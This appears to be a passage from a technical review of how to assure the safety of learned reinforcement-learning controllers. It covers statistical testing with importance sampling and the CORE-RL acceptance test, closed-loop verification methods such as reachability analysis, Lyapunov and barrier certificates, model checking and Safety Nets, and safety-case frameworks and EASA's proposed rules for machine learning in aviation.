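*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) explains that the estimate is right on average only if the tests have some chance of sampling every condition in which a failure could occur. An adversary that always plays its best attack does not meet this requirement. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) meets it with a "defensive mixture", which draws some of the tests from the ordinary distribution.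 If 10% of the tests come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10, which allows a high-confidence bound to be calculated. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) also reweights the results of a directed search, but for systems with random outcomes it divides by the sum of the weights. That estimate approaches the true rate only as the number of tests grows.

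Uesato and colleagues also used their predictor for importance sampling. They needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They acknowledge that if the predictor underrates some dangerous condition, a limited number of tests will often underestimate the failure rate. They suggest running random tests as well, and using the estimate from the random tests if those find several failures.

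Disturbances at every timestep make reweighting harder because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight after 100 steps is about 14,000, and if each is 0.9, it is about 0.00003. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. Delecki and colleagues trained a network to choose disturbances based on the current state and got more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four simulated systems.

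In a recent application, this approach achieved much less on hardware than in simulation. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used a learned risk score to choose terrain for a simulated four-legged robot. From about 120,000 weighted runs, they estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000, which fell to 1.47 after they added a specialist policy for risky situations. On matched runs, the change turned 681 failures into successes but also turned 335 successes into failures. A lower failure rate can thus hide new failures, which a safety team should examine individually.

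He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. They ran 50 weighted trials and estimated a failure rate of 11.2% for the original policy, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. Because the weights were so unequal, the effective sample size was only about 12. The same risk model also chose the training scenarios and decided when the specialist took over. A danger the model underestimates would therefore be rare in training, fail to trigger the specialist and seldom appear in the tests. A safety team would do better to build a separate model for testing.

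### CORE-RL's acceptance test

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an acceptance test for customers who receive a policy as a sealed program or remote service. The customer can submit states and receive actions, but cannot inspect the policy or its training. An episode fails if the policy misses its goal or its total safety cost exceeds a budget. Counting both prevents a policy from looking safe because it ends every episode early. The policy passes if the 90% confidence Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%.

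GS and colleagues trained 12 policies in Safety-Gymnasium, using four algorithms on three tasks, and ran 10,000 independent episodes in each test setting. Each noise test had nine settings, so they divided the 10% allowance for error by nine (a Bonferroni correction) so that all nine bounds would hold at once with 90% confidence.

Without noise, two of the 12 policies passed. A third policy, which drives a simulated car, failed in 4.6% of episodes and had a bound of 5.1%. Without the correction, its bound would have been about 4.9%, and it would have passed.

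The next table shows four policies for a simulated robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The tests added 5% noise to the robot's actions. A "multiplier" is the automatically adjusted penalty in a constrained MDP.

| Training algorithm | Mean reward | Missed the goal | Exceeded the cost budget | Failed either way | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 27.0 | 0% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 12.9% |
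| PPO | 26.5 | 0% | 10.9% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| TRPO with multiplier | 21.7 | 0.9% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| PPO with multiplier | 11.1 | 5.7% | 2.5% | 8.1% | 8.7% |

The two policies with the highest rewards failed most often, and only the third passed. A customer who chose the policy with the highest reward would have chosen the worst one. Imrie and colleagues advise assuming that the reward shows little more than whether the policy is learning and whether it has converged. CORE-RL also calculates a lower bound on the mean reward, but the bound was too loose to be useful. For the policy that passed, the mean was 21.7 and the bound was −278.

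That policy coped with noise in its actions but not in its sensors. Random sensor noise of 5% raised its failure rate from 2.9% to 38.9%, and noise of 10% raised it to 67.4%. A supposedly adversarial disturbance of up to 6% left the rate at 2.9%, while uniform random noise of 5% raised it to 25.2%. If both were measured on the same scale, a true worst-case disturbance of up to 6% would do at least as much damage as the 5% random noise. Either the scales differ or the attack was weak, so passing that test is poor evidence of robustness.

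The verdict also depends heavily on the cost budget. GS and colleagues allowed a cost of 100 per episode but had used multipliers in training to keep the policies' average cost below 25. For a simulated four-legged robot under the adversarial disturbances, the upper bound averaged 3.2% with a budget of 100, 37.6% with 50 and 79.5% with 25. A customer therefore has to derive the budget from the hazard analysis before seeing the results.

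All these tests took place in simulation. GS and colleagues also trained only one policy per algorithm and task, so their results describe those 12 frozen policies and not the algorithms. A customer who uses a remote service has to make sure the vendor does not replace the tested version.

### Picking winners and testing again

Training the same algorithm with different random seeds produces different policies, and developers keep the one that does best in internal tests. Its score therefore tends to overstate its true success rate. Suppose a team trains ten policies, each with a true success rate of 58%, and tests each in 1,000 trials. There is about a two-thirds chance that at least one scores 60% or more, and the best score will average about 60.4%. To remove this bias, the team needs to test the chosen policy in fresh trials. The verifiers did this for the delivery vehicle with 500 random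 trials, and the result of 60.8% shows no sign that the policy was selected because of a lucky score.

If failures are rare, random testing may not identify the best policy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy and found that 36 never fell during random testing. The tests gave them no basis for choosing among these 36, although the policies' true failure rates differed. Using their predictor, they selected a policy more than three times as reliable as a random choice from the 36.

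Retesting after each failure creates a similar bias. Suppose the verifiers pass any policy that collides in at most 25 of 250 near-obstacle trials. A policy with a true collision rate of 12% then has a 19% chance of passing. If the developers keep retraining it without improving it, and the verifiers run new trials on each version, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is about two thirds. Reusing starting positions that the developers have already seen can create an even larger bias.

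Verifiers can account for this by deciding the number of attempts in advance. If they plan five attempts and want to keep the total chance of accepting a policy with a collision rate at or above the 10% limit to 5%, they can allow a 1% chance on each attempt. The pass mark then falls from 16 collisions to 14. They should also record the failed attempts in the safety case.

Extending a single test until it passes has the same effect. GS and colleagues calculate that a policy can pass at the 5% threshold with no failures in 45 episodes, one failure in 77, two in 105 or three in 132. They suggest adding episodes as long as a pass still looks feasible. But if a tester checks at each of these four points and stops at the first pass, a policy with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes about 20% of the time, twice the intended 10%. The tester should either fix the number of episodes beforehand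 or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

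## Proving properties of the policy in closed loop

No number of test missions can show that a policy never fails. A mathematical proof can cover every starting state in a region, but it applies to a model of the machine, and the effort required grows steeply with the number of variables in that model.

### Why a proof about the network is not enough

Most tools for verifying neural networks check a single decision: whether the output satisfies some condition for every input in a given region. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call this step-wise verification in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. In their example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the tool must show that the policy never chooses "forward" for any sensor noise within a stated bound.

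A robot can crash even if a proof of this kind is correct. Suppose a tool proves that the braking robot's policy commands full braking whenever a wall is within 1 metre. At 2 metres per second the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it still hits the wall.

Step-wise tools can still help engineers find where a policy decides badly. Marzari and colleagues compare methods on VCAS, a simplified version of the vertical advice in ACAS X. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole region of inputs that lead to an unsafe output. A sampling-based method covered 90.5% of that region in 0.3 seconds. That is enough for choosing new training cases, but it can't prove safety because it misses the other 9.5%.

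A closed-loop proof has to include the machine. If $x_t$ is the state, $e_t$ the sensor error, $w_t$ a disturbance such as wind, and $f$ the model of the dynamics, then

$$x_{t+1} = f\bigl(x_t,\ \pi(x_t + e_t),\ w_t\bigr)$$

The claim is that $x_t$ stays in the safe set at every step, for every starting state in a set $X_0$ and all errors and disturbances within stated bounds. For the landing drone, $X_0$ might contain every position within 2 metres of a point above the pad, at speeds up to 1 metre per second. If the policy has a memory, as a recurrent network does, the proof must also cover every memory state a real flight could produce. Marzari and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

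### Following every possible state forward

Reachability analysis takes the set of starting states and calculates a set that must contain every state reachable one timestep later. It repeats this up to a chosen time limit, called the horizon. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, no run of the model can become unsafe within the horizon.

The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow quickly. Suppose a drone is up to 1 metre to either side of its target and each correction halves the error $x$, so the correction is $u = -0.5x$. A tool that bounds $x$ and $u$ separately adds the ranges $[-1, 1]$ and $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and gets $[-1.5, 1.5]$ for the next error. After ten steps, the true error is at most a millimetre, but the calculated bound is about 58 metres. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early closed-loop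 tools often had large errors of this general kind.

Newer tools track how the action depends on the state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this. It places a linear lower and upper bound on every operation in the network and the dynamics, then combines them into bounds on the final result. In the drone example, this gives the exact answer, $0.5x$. If the bounds are too loose to be conclusive, the verifier splits the region and computes new bounds for each part, processing tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

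On a nonlinear adaptive cruise control benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), this verifier settled 50 cases, proving 34 and finding counterexamples in 16. The fifth-placed tool settled 19. In a yearly competition for closed-loop systems, researchers ran four tools on 12 benchmarks, according to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026). Long horizons and many state variables remain difficult, which *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) attributes mainly to the strong nonlinearity of the networks.

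A calculated set supports a safety claim only if no part of it overlaps the unsafe region. Under the definition printed by Marzari and colleagues, a violation occurs only when the whole output set lies inside the unsafe region. A team that took "no violation" under this definition to mean "safe" could accept a policy that is unsafe for half its inputs.

### Certificates without a time limit

A Lyapunov function $V$, the energy-like measure behind the library of 81 drone controllers, can remove the horizon. Developers often train a second neural network to serve as $V$. Write $g(x)$ for the next state under the policy, and let $B$ be a box around the target state. Li and colleagues have the verifier check that every $x$ in $B$ satisfies

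$$\bigl[\,V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ g(x) \in B\,\bigr] \quad \text{or} \quad V(x) \ge \rho$$

where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. If a run starts in $B$ with $V$ below $\rho$, then $V$ is smaller at the next step and the state is still in $B$. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a check of single steps proves that the run never leaves the region and eventually approaches the target.

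Disturbances weaken the decrease in $V$. If wind can add up to $v$ to $V$ in one step, a drone at the edge of the region will have a $V$ of at most $(1-\kappa)\rho + v$ after the next step. It stays in the region if $v \le \kappa\rho$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1$, the proof holds for gusts that add at most 0.1 per step. If gusts can add 0.15, the proof fails, although the drone might still stay in the region.

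Barrier functions, which are also used in run-time filters, can certify a frozen policy directly. The verifier checks that the policy's own action never lets the safety margin $h$ shrink too fast. Li and colleagues also describe a weaker condition, which requires only that some available action would keep $h$ from shrinking too fast. In a safety case, the weaker result can support the claim that a filter will always have a safe action available, but it is not evidence that the policy chooses one.

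Developers can make a certificate easier to prove by using the verifier's bounds in training. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a training loss that reaches zero only when the barrier certificate is valid, so no separate check is needed. If training fails to find a certificate, the policy may still be safe. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes how to find counterexamples to a certificate, but even a counterexample does not show that the policy itself can fail.

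### Calculating a probability from a model

For requirements that allow a certain share of failures, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the probability of an event in an MDP whose transition probabilities engineers have specified. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains how the tool COOL-MC does this for a learned policy. From the initial state, the tool computes the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. This produces a Markov chain containing every state the policy can reach in the model, including those that random trials would almost never visit.

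A model checker can also calculate the highest probability of success that any policy could achieve. If that maximum were 58% for the delivery vehicle near an obstacle, retraining could not meet a 60% requirement, and the team would have to change the requirement or the vehicle.

In 2017, Mason and colleagues used model checking before training. In their test problem, an agent collected flags in a building where security cameras at some doorways could catch it. The agent had to reach the exit with a probability of at least 75% and collect more than two flags. They chose three plans that met both constraints in a small model of the building, then restricted a learner to each plan in turn.

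| Verified plan | Reached the exit | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 72% | 4.01 |
| A | 90% | 2.85 |
| B | 81% | 3.62 |
| C | 78% | 4.50 |

All three restricted learners met the 75% limit, and the ordinary learner did not. Plan C also earned a higher reward than ordinary learning, so the restriction evidently helped the learner find a better route. But the guarantee depends on the camera probabilities. If a route passes two cameras that each catch the agent 5% of the time, it succeeds 90% of the time. If the true figure is 15% per camera, it succeeds only 72% of the time, which is below the limit.

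*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks using policies calculated this way. In a real-world trial, these policies outperformed hand-designed ones. For learned controllers, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists finding correct and useful abstractions of the environment as an open challenge.

### The delivery vehicle's Markov chain

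The delivery vehicle's verifiers had no such model of its environment, so they estimated the transition probabilities from frequencies in 5,000 trials. Imrie and colleagues count the resulting success rate of 60.4%, close to the 60.8% from random trials, as further evidence of compliance. But a short calculation shows that a chain built this way only reproduces the success rate of the 5,000 trials used to build it.

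The reason is that the state includes the remaining energy, which acts as a clock because it falls by one at every timestep. No trial can therefore visit the same state twice. Let $N$ be the number of trials, $n(s)$ the number that pass through state $s$, and $n(s \to s')$ the number that go from $s$ to $s'$. The estimated transition probability is $n(s \to s')/n(s)$. Suppose the chain reaches each state $s$ at one energy level with probability $n(s)/N$. Its probability of reaching $s'$ at the next level is then

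$$\sum_{s} \frac{n(s)}{N} \cdot \frac{n(s \to s')}{n(s)} = \sum_{s} \frac{n(s \to s')}{N} = \frac{n(s')}{N}$$

If the chain takes its starting states from the same trials, the assumption holds at the start and therefore at every level. Summing over the states in which the vehicle has arrived gives the number of successful trials divided by $N$.

For example, suppose six of ten trials pass on the left of the obstacle, of which five succeed, and four pass on the right, of which one succeeds. The chain gives a success rate of $0.6 \times 5/6 + 0.4 \times 1/4 = 0.6$, which is the six successes in ten trials. The same holds for the collision rate and the mean time in unsafe zones, however crudely the states describe the vehicle's position. If the verifiers grouped energy into coarser bands, the result could differ from the trials, but only because of the grouping.

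The chain's results should therefore count as 5,000 ordinary trials with 3,020 successes and 290 collisions. The 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 6.4%, well below the 10% limit. The lower bound on the success rate is about 59.3%, so even this larger sample does not establish a success rate of at least 60%. The agreement between 60.4% and 60.8% shows only that two batches of trials in the same simulator gave similar results.

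The verifiers could give each transition probability a confidence interval and have the model checker calculate the worst case, so that it would no longer treat estimates for rarely visited states as certain. With 250 energy levels and, say, ten levels for each of the two distances, the chain would have 25,000 states. The 5,000 trials contain at most 1.25 million timesteps, or 50 visits per state on average. Fifty visits without a collision are compatible with a collision probability of up to 5.8% at that step, so the worst case over a whole mission would probably be useless unless the chain had fewer states.

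Using fewer states requires a justified abstraction. The published state omits the vehicle's heading, speed and distance from the goal, so a vehicle 0.3 metres from the obstacle and driving towards it can be in the same state as one driving away. The verifiers could split the visits to each state by heading and check whether the next states differ. If they found a set of variables that passed these checks, they could estimate the vehicle's movement from all timesteps together instead of separately for each energy level. They could then test the model by comparing its predicted success rate for starts near the obstacle with the measured 57.6%.

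A model built from physics would be even more independent. The verifiers could derive the vehicle's motion from its wheel speeds, calculate the 48 range readings from the positions of the objects, and query the policy in every reachable state, as COOL-MC does. This could uncover a mistake in the simulator or a rare path to a collision that none of the 5,000 trials took.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

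Developers can also choose a policy that is easier to verify, such as a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of threshold tests. One test might check whether a pole leans more than 0.01 radians to the right. If a box of possible states straddles that threshold, the verifier splits the box there, and all states within a part get the same action.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) combines this with training in a loop. The verifier follows boxes of states forward until one becomes unsafe, then traces that box back to an earlier region from which the policy might still have recovered. Half of the next training episodes start in such regions and the rest in ordinary starting states. The verifier then checks the new tree, and the loop repeats.

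König and colleagues tested the method on two standard simulated tasks. In one, a cart must keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright for 200 steps. In the other, a car must build up enough speed to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. The comparison method ran the same loop without the counterexamples.

| Task | State variables | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole: mean number of steps proved safe | 4 | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
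| Car: runs ending in a full proof | 2 | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

The gap between 53 and 46 could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for the pole, where the counterexamples led to a longer proof in 26 of 48 matched pairs after three rounds and a shorter one in only 5. But no pole policy was proved safe for all 200 steps, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially. If every box split in two at each step, there would be about a billion after 30 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples. The longer proofs also came with a drop in mean return, from 496 to 423 out of 500.

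The study also shows that verification can reveal failures that testing is likely to miss. König and colleagues checked six pole-balancing policies with near-perfect returns, and none could be verified for 200 steps. In simulation, one failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a tester would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A failed verification can be a false alarm, because the boxes enclosing the reachable states are slightly too large, but the simulated failures confirmed that this policy can fail.

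### Correcting a network with a table

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, start from a policy that already exists as a table. Engineers calculated the advice of an aircraft collision-avoidance system for every point on a grid of situations, but the table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, far more than current avionics offer. A neural network can store most of it in much less space, with some errors. A Safety Net removes these errors in three steps:

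1. Developers train networks to reproduce the table.
2. They run the networks on every grid point and save the correct advice wherever a network gets it wrong.
3. In service, the system looks for the situation in this smaller table first, and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for VCAS and for HCAS, which advises pilots to turn left or right.

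| System | Networks | Grid points | Correct without the table | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

By construction, the combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, however poor the networks are. The guarantee does not cover situations between grid points, which the system rounds to the nearest point. HCAS uses 41 bearings, which are 9 degrees apart if they are evenly spaced. At its maximum range of 56,000 feet, another aircraft could then be about 4,400 feet to one side of the position for which the system gives advice. The original tables interpolate between points instead. An earlier Safety Net proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach.

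Agreement with a table also doesn't prove that the table's advice prevents collisions. That proof requires a separate closed-loop analysis. Scaling up will be difficult too, because the full horizontal system would, by Christensen and colleagues' estimate, have about 1.2 billion states per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. Most learned controllers also have no table of correct actions to start from.

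### When a proof is worth its cost

A team should attempt a closed-loop proof only if its engineers can defend a model of the dynamics and bound the model's errors. The proof is worth the effort mainly when the requirement allows almost no failures, because testing takes less effort when the limits are lenient. The choice of method depends on the requirement and on what the team already has.

| Situation | Method | What it proves |
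|---|---|---|
| A short manoeuvre with few state variables | Reachability analysis | No violation within the horizon |
| Staying in a region indefinitely, such as hovering | Lyapunov or barrier certificate | No violation at any time |
| A permitted failure probability and a small, well-founded model | Probabilistic model checking | The failure probability in the model |
| A network that is too hard to verify, and a tree that performs well enough | Decision tree with reachability analysis | No violation within the horizon |
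| A complete table of actions that is too large for the hardware | Safety Net | Agreement with the table at every grid point |
| No defensible model | Testing and a safeguard | Nothing about the policy in closed loop |

For the delivery vehicle, trials are the easiest way to check the 60% success rate and the 10% collision limit. The limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones allows no exceptions, so it would be a better candidate for a proof. But the pole task has only four variables, while a proof for every possible vehicle layout would have to cover the positions of ten objects, which take 20 numbers, as well as the vehicle's own position and motion. A safeguard that counts the timesteps and steers the vehicle out in time would probably take less work.

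Retraining invalidates a proof about the policy, so the team should either wait to verify the policy until the design is nearly final or automate the verification. In the VESPA study, one verification took a median of 180 seconds for the pole and 23 seconds for the car, which is fast enough to repeat after every training run.

A proof's assumptions must appear in the assurance argument as claims with their own evidence. For the landing drone, they would include the following:

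| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The real drone always moves within the range the model predicts | Replays of flights that nobody used to fit the model |
| Wind and other disturbances stay within their bounds | Weather limits for operation and wind measurements on site |
| Sensor errors and delays stay within their bounds | Bench tests and time-stamped sensor messages |
| Every landing begins in the proven set of starting states | A check before the policy takes control |
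| The horizon is long enough | The longest recorded landings beside the horizon |
| The formal property matches the safety requirement | Independent review, with example flights that should pass and fail |
| The abstraction keeps every detail that affects safety | Comparisons of transition frequencies across the omitted variables |
| The installed policy, its timestep and its arithmetic match the verified ones | A file checksum and a verifier that accounts for rounding errors |

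Delay deserves particular attention because a proof can easily omit it, as the certificate for the 81 drone controllers did.

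## How far the published frameworks reach and what regulators ask for

A proof, a set of trials or a review of the reward supports only part of an assurance argument, so engineers also need a way to decide which parts the argument must contain. AMLAS-RL is one of several published frameworks for deciding this. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines an argument for systems that keep learning in service. Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) wrote a safety case for a controller on the Quanser QCar, a small physical car. Dearstyne and colleagues devised a set of questions called SAFE-RL, and Ribeiro and colleagues devised a certification scheme for air transport.

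| Proposal | What it is meant to establish | Steps covered | Evidence produced | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bragg and Habli | The system stays acceptably safe while it changes its own behaviour | Mainly operation | None | No |
| QCar safety case | An existing controller is acceptably safe | Three of the six AMLAS stages | A safety case for one controller | Yes |
| Dearstyne and colleagues | The learned component is safe and trustworthy | Design, training, operation, analysis after a failure | Written answers from three experts | No results from hardware |
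| Ribeiro and colleagues | The model meets the requirements for its level of risk | Choice of algorithm through to recertification | None, but a list of what applicants must supply | No |

### An argument for systems that keep changing

A conventional safety case depends on predictions that engineers make during design. If a system goes on learning, it may decide differently tomorrow, and those predictions may no longer hold. Bragg and Habli therefore divide the top claim according to what the system is doing at the time:

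- It is operating in a safe configuration.
- It is changing its behaviour in response to a reward or penalty, without introducing new hazardous behaviour.
- It cannot make such a change safely, so it is moving to a fail-safe state, and the move itself is safe.
- It is in the fail-safe state.

The move needs its own claim because giving up control can be dangerous. In one example, a car keeps control until its speed and the driving conditions are suitable for a handover to the driver. For the first claim, they suggest verification evidence, some of it collected at run time. They leave the evidence for the other three claims to later work.

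The argument also depends on the system detecting in time that it should stop adapting. Bragg and Habli want designers to find leading indicators, warning signs that appear before an accident, but they acknowledge that this requires understanding how the learned system behaves. Suppose a controller updates once a minute and one update in 10,000 makes it hazardous, or about one a week. If a monitor catches 60% of these in time, roughly what the detectors in the robot-arm study achieved, one gets through about every 17 days.

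Designers could limit what the system may learn, but the limits might stop it from learning the safest action. Bragg and Habli also raise the possibility of a system that writes and updates its own safety case, which they call "highly contentious". A single fault, such as a wrong sensor reading, could then corrupt both the controller's behaviour and its argument that the behaviour is safe.

For a frozen policy, the claim about safe changes applies only when developers install an update. They could support the claim by retesting the new version, which is much easier than showing that every change a learning algorithm might make is safe.

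Sivakumar and colleagues wrote their safety case for the QCar after its controller had been built. According to Imrie and colleagues, they applied three AMLAS stages to the controller. A physical car can reveal problems that a simulator omits, but starting late limits what a safety team can change. If the team finds that a requirement conflicts with the controller's main goal, the developers have to retrain the controller. A team that finds the conflict during stage 2 can tell the developers before training begins. The AMLAS templates form a safety case only when all of them are completed, so a team that skips three stages has to support the claims from those stages in some other way.

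### SAFE-RL's questions

SAFE-RL has three goals: readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. Dearstyne and colleagues divide these into ten subgoals, with 17 questions in total. They also count 7 questions for robustness, 6 for generalisability, 10 for safety and 4 for transparency. These add up to 27, probably because some of the 17 questions count under more than one heading.

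Three experts applied the framework to their own work. One was developing drones that avoid obstacles and keep apart, another was planning battery-efficient drone routes, and the third was working on the command and control of small ground vehicles. The two drone experts co-wrote the paper, and the third had commented on a draft of the framework. Their answers show that people who know the framework can use it, but not that an outside team would find the same problems.

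One question is whether the system can detect unfamiliar conditions. The first expert answered yes and named the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation lies from the average of the training data, relative to how much the data vary. The second had no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have some form of anomaly detection. The question was useful because it exposed a gap that the writer of a safety case might have left out.

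A "yes" is less informative, because even a detector as slow as the one in the moon-lander study would justify that answer. A better question would be what share of failures the detector catches early enough for the fallback to prevent them.

Another question is whether the system highlights critical information for the human overseer. The first expert described a planned display that "will provide" the drones' proposed paths and minimum separations. The ground-vehicle expert marked the question as not applicable because nobody except their trainers would oversee the vehicles in service. A reviewer would still need to decide whether that is acceptable.

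### Certification by level of risk

Ribeiro and colleagues assign each application to one of four levels, based on how critical it is to safety and how much authority the model has relative to a human. At Level D, a failure reduces safety margins, but a human operator can compensate. At Level C, it could injure a few people, at Level B it could kill people, and at Level A it could kill many. Applicants must meet the requirements of their own level and all lower ones, and when in doubt they should assume the higher level.

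The requirements cover six areas. Three of them show how the demands increase:

| Area | Level D | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment | The applicant declares that it fairly represents operations | Proven similarity; main uncertainties tested and validated | A high-fidelity simulator or a safe real environment; all possible uncertainties tested and validated |
| Actions | No forbidden actions in the most common states | No forbidden actions and no temporary "bad" states | As for Level B, with safeguards and contingency plans |
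| Updates | The applicant declares that existing functions will not suffer | New certification after retraining | New certification after any change |

In four of the six areas, the applicant can meet the Level D requirement with a declaration. This may be enough where a human can compensate for the model's errors, but it gives an assessor nothing to check. Applicants who have logged their training conditions could attach the log with little extra work.

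The requirements for the higher levels, by contrast, can be too strict to meet literally. They call for a list of "all possible" uncertainties, which no applicant can prove complete. At Levels A and B, an applicant who uses a neural network must also restrict it to combinations of states and actions that the tests have covered. A drone never returns to exactly the same position, speed and wind, so under a literal reading it could never fly. Each test therefore has to represent a region of similar states, and the applicant needs further evidence, such as a closed-loop proof, about the untested states in that region. The requirement is easier to meet for a policy stored as a table, because engineers can check every entry.

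Ribeiro and colleagues rate air traffic control among the most critical applications. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a learned controller that directs aircraft by changing their heading and altitude. Its simulator predicts flight paths using data from more than 20 million flights handled by NATS, the British air traffic service. Those data could help show that the simulator resembles real operations. But the recorded flights presumably followed human controllers' instructions, so a safety team should check whether the learned controller issues combinations of instructions that are rare in the data.

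Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a reinforcement-learning model can adapt to unexpected interactions between aircraft by training in the operational environment. Their rule on updates conflicts with this advantage, because a Level A model would need a new certification after every update. In practice, only a frozen policy could qualify at that level. They chose the rule because retraining can change all the weights, which in effect produces a new model. They planned to try the scheme next on applications in the final stage of development.

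### What EASA has proposed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides which aircraft and equipment may fly in the EU. Its early guidance on machine learning covered only supervised learning. On 10 November 2025 it published draft rules, NPA 2025-07, which EASA presents as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later.

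The comment period ended in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is due to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

EASA's guidance is further ahead than its rules. On 3 June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI. According to EASA (2026), this issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation. Comments were due by 12 August. On 5 December, EASA's consultation page still offered the proposed issue, and neither a final version nor the second rule proposal seems to have appeared by then. The concept paper is not binding. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of its opening chapters, it contains objectives developers can act on but no definitive guidance.

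EASA sorts systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention. Unlike Ribeiro and colleagues' levels, these do not measure how much harm a failure could do. A drone that lands on rooftops by itself would be at Level 3. NPA 2025-07 does not cover it, because the draft is limited to Levels 1 and 2 and also excludes reinforcement learning. Proposed Issue 03 includes both Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

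### What evidence a learned controller would need

In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it expects for AI in general. Applicants should show that the system performs its intended function safely within its declared operating domain. The evidence includes requirements, verification, robustness tests, monitoring, version control and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The assurance effort should match the risk and how much people rely on the system.

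EASA also suggests asking applicants how they selected and labelled their data sets. Developers of a controller that learns from reward would instead have to explain the simulator, the reward and the training plan, and the concept paper gives them a place to do so. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the concept paper's central idea as judging a learned system by its training data, scenarios or knowledge base, because engineers cannot trace each output to a written rule. But they can show that an output occurred within the conditions they declared the system could handle.

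Applicants largely have to define those conditions themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA makes the operating domain central to its approach but gives developers no further guidance on defining it. The paper proposes a table format for the definition. The format can make the choice of parameters explicit, but developers still have to show that they have not omitted an important one, such as rotor wear.

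Christensen and colleagues add that EASA's objectives call for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may do on new cases than in training. A standard bound shows how demanding this is. Suppose developers train on $n$ randomly drawn scenarios and could have ended up with any of $M$ policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true failure rate of the policy they choose exceeds its failure rate on those scenarios by at most

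$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A small network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each allows up to $2^{320{,}000}$ policies. With 1,000 scenarios and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 10.5, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 1. If verifiers instead run the finished policy in 1,000 fresh scenarios, $M$ is 1 and the bound falls to 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. Mathematicians have derived tighter bounds for neural networks, but testing in fresh scenarios is usually easier.

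*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also reports that EASA would let developers collect experience in "shadow operations", in which a system runs in the background while a person or an older system stays in control. This works well for an object detector, since its output barely affects what the camera records, but less well for a controller. While a human pilot lands the drone, the learned policy receives data only from the states the pilot reaches, so the team can't tell from the log whether the policy would recover from its own mistakes. The team could use shadow operations to check the sensors, measure delays and find situations in which the policy would act differently from the pilot, but would need other evidence of how the policy performs when it controls the drone.

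For advanced automation, EASA proposes that a separate oversight system could replace a human supervisor. As with a run-time monitor, the applicant would have to show that this system does not share the policy's sources of error.

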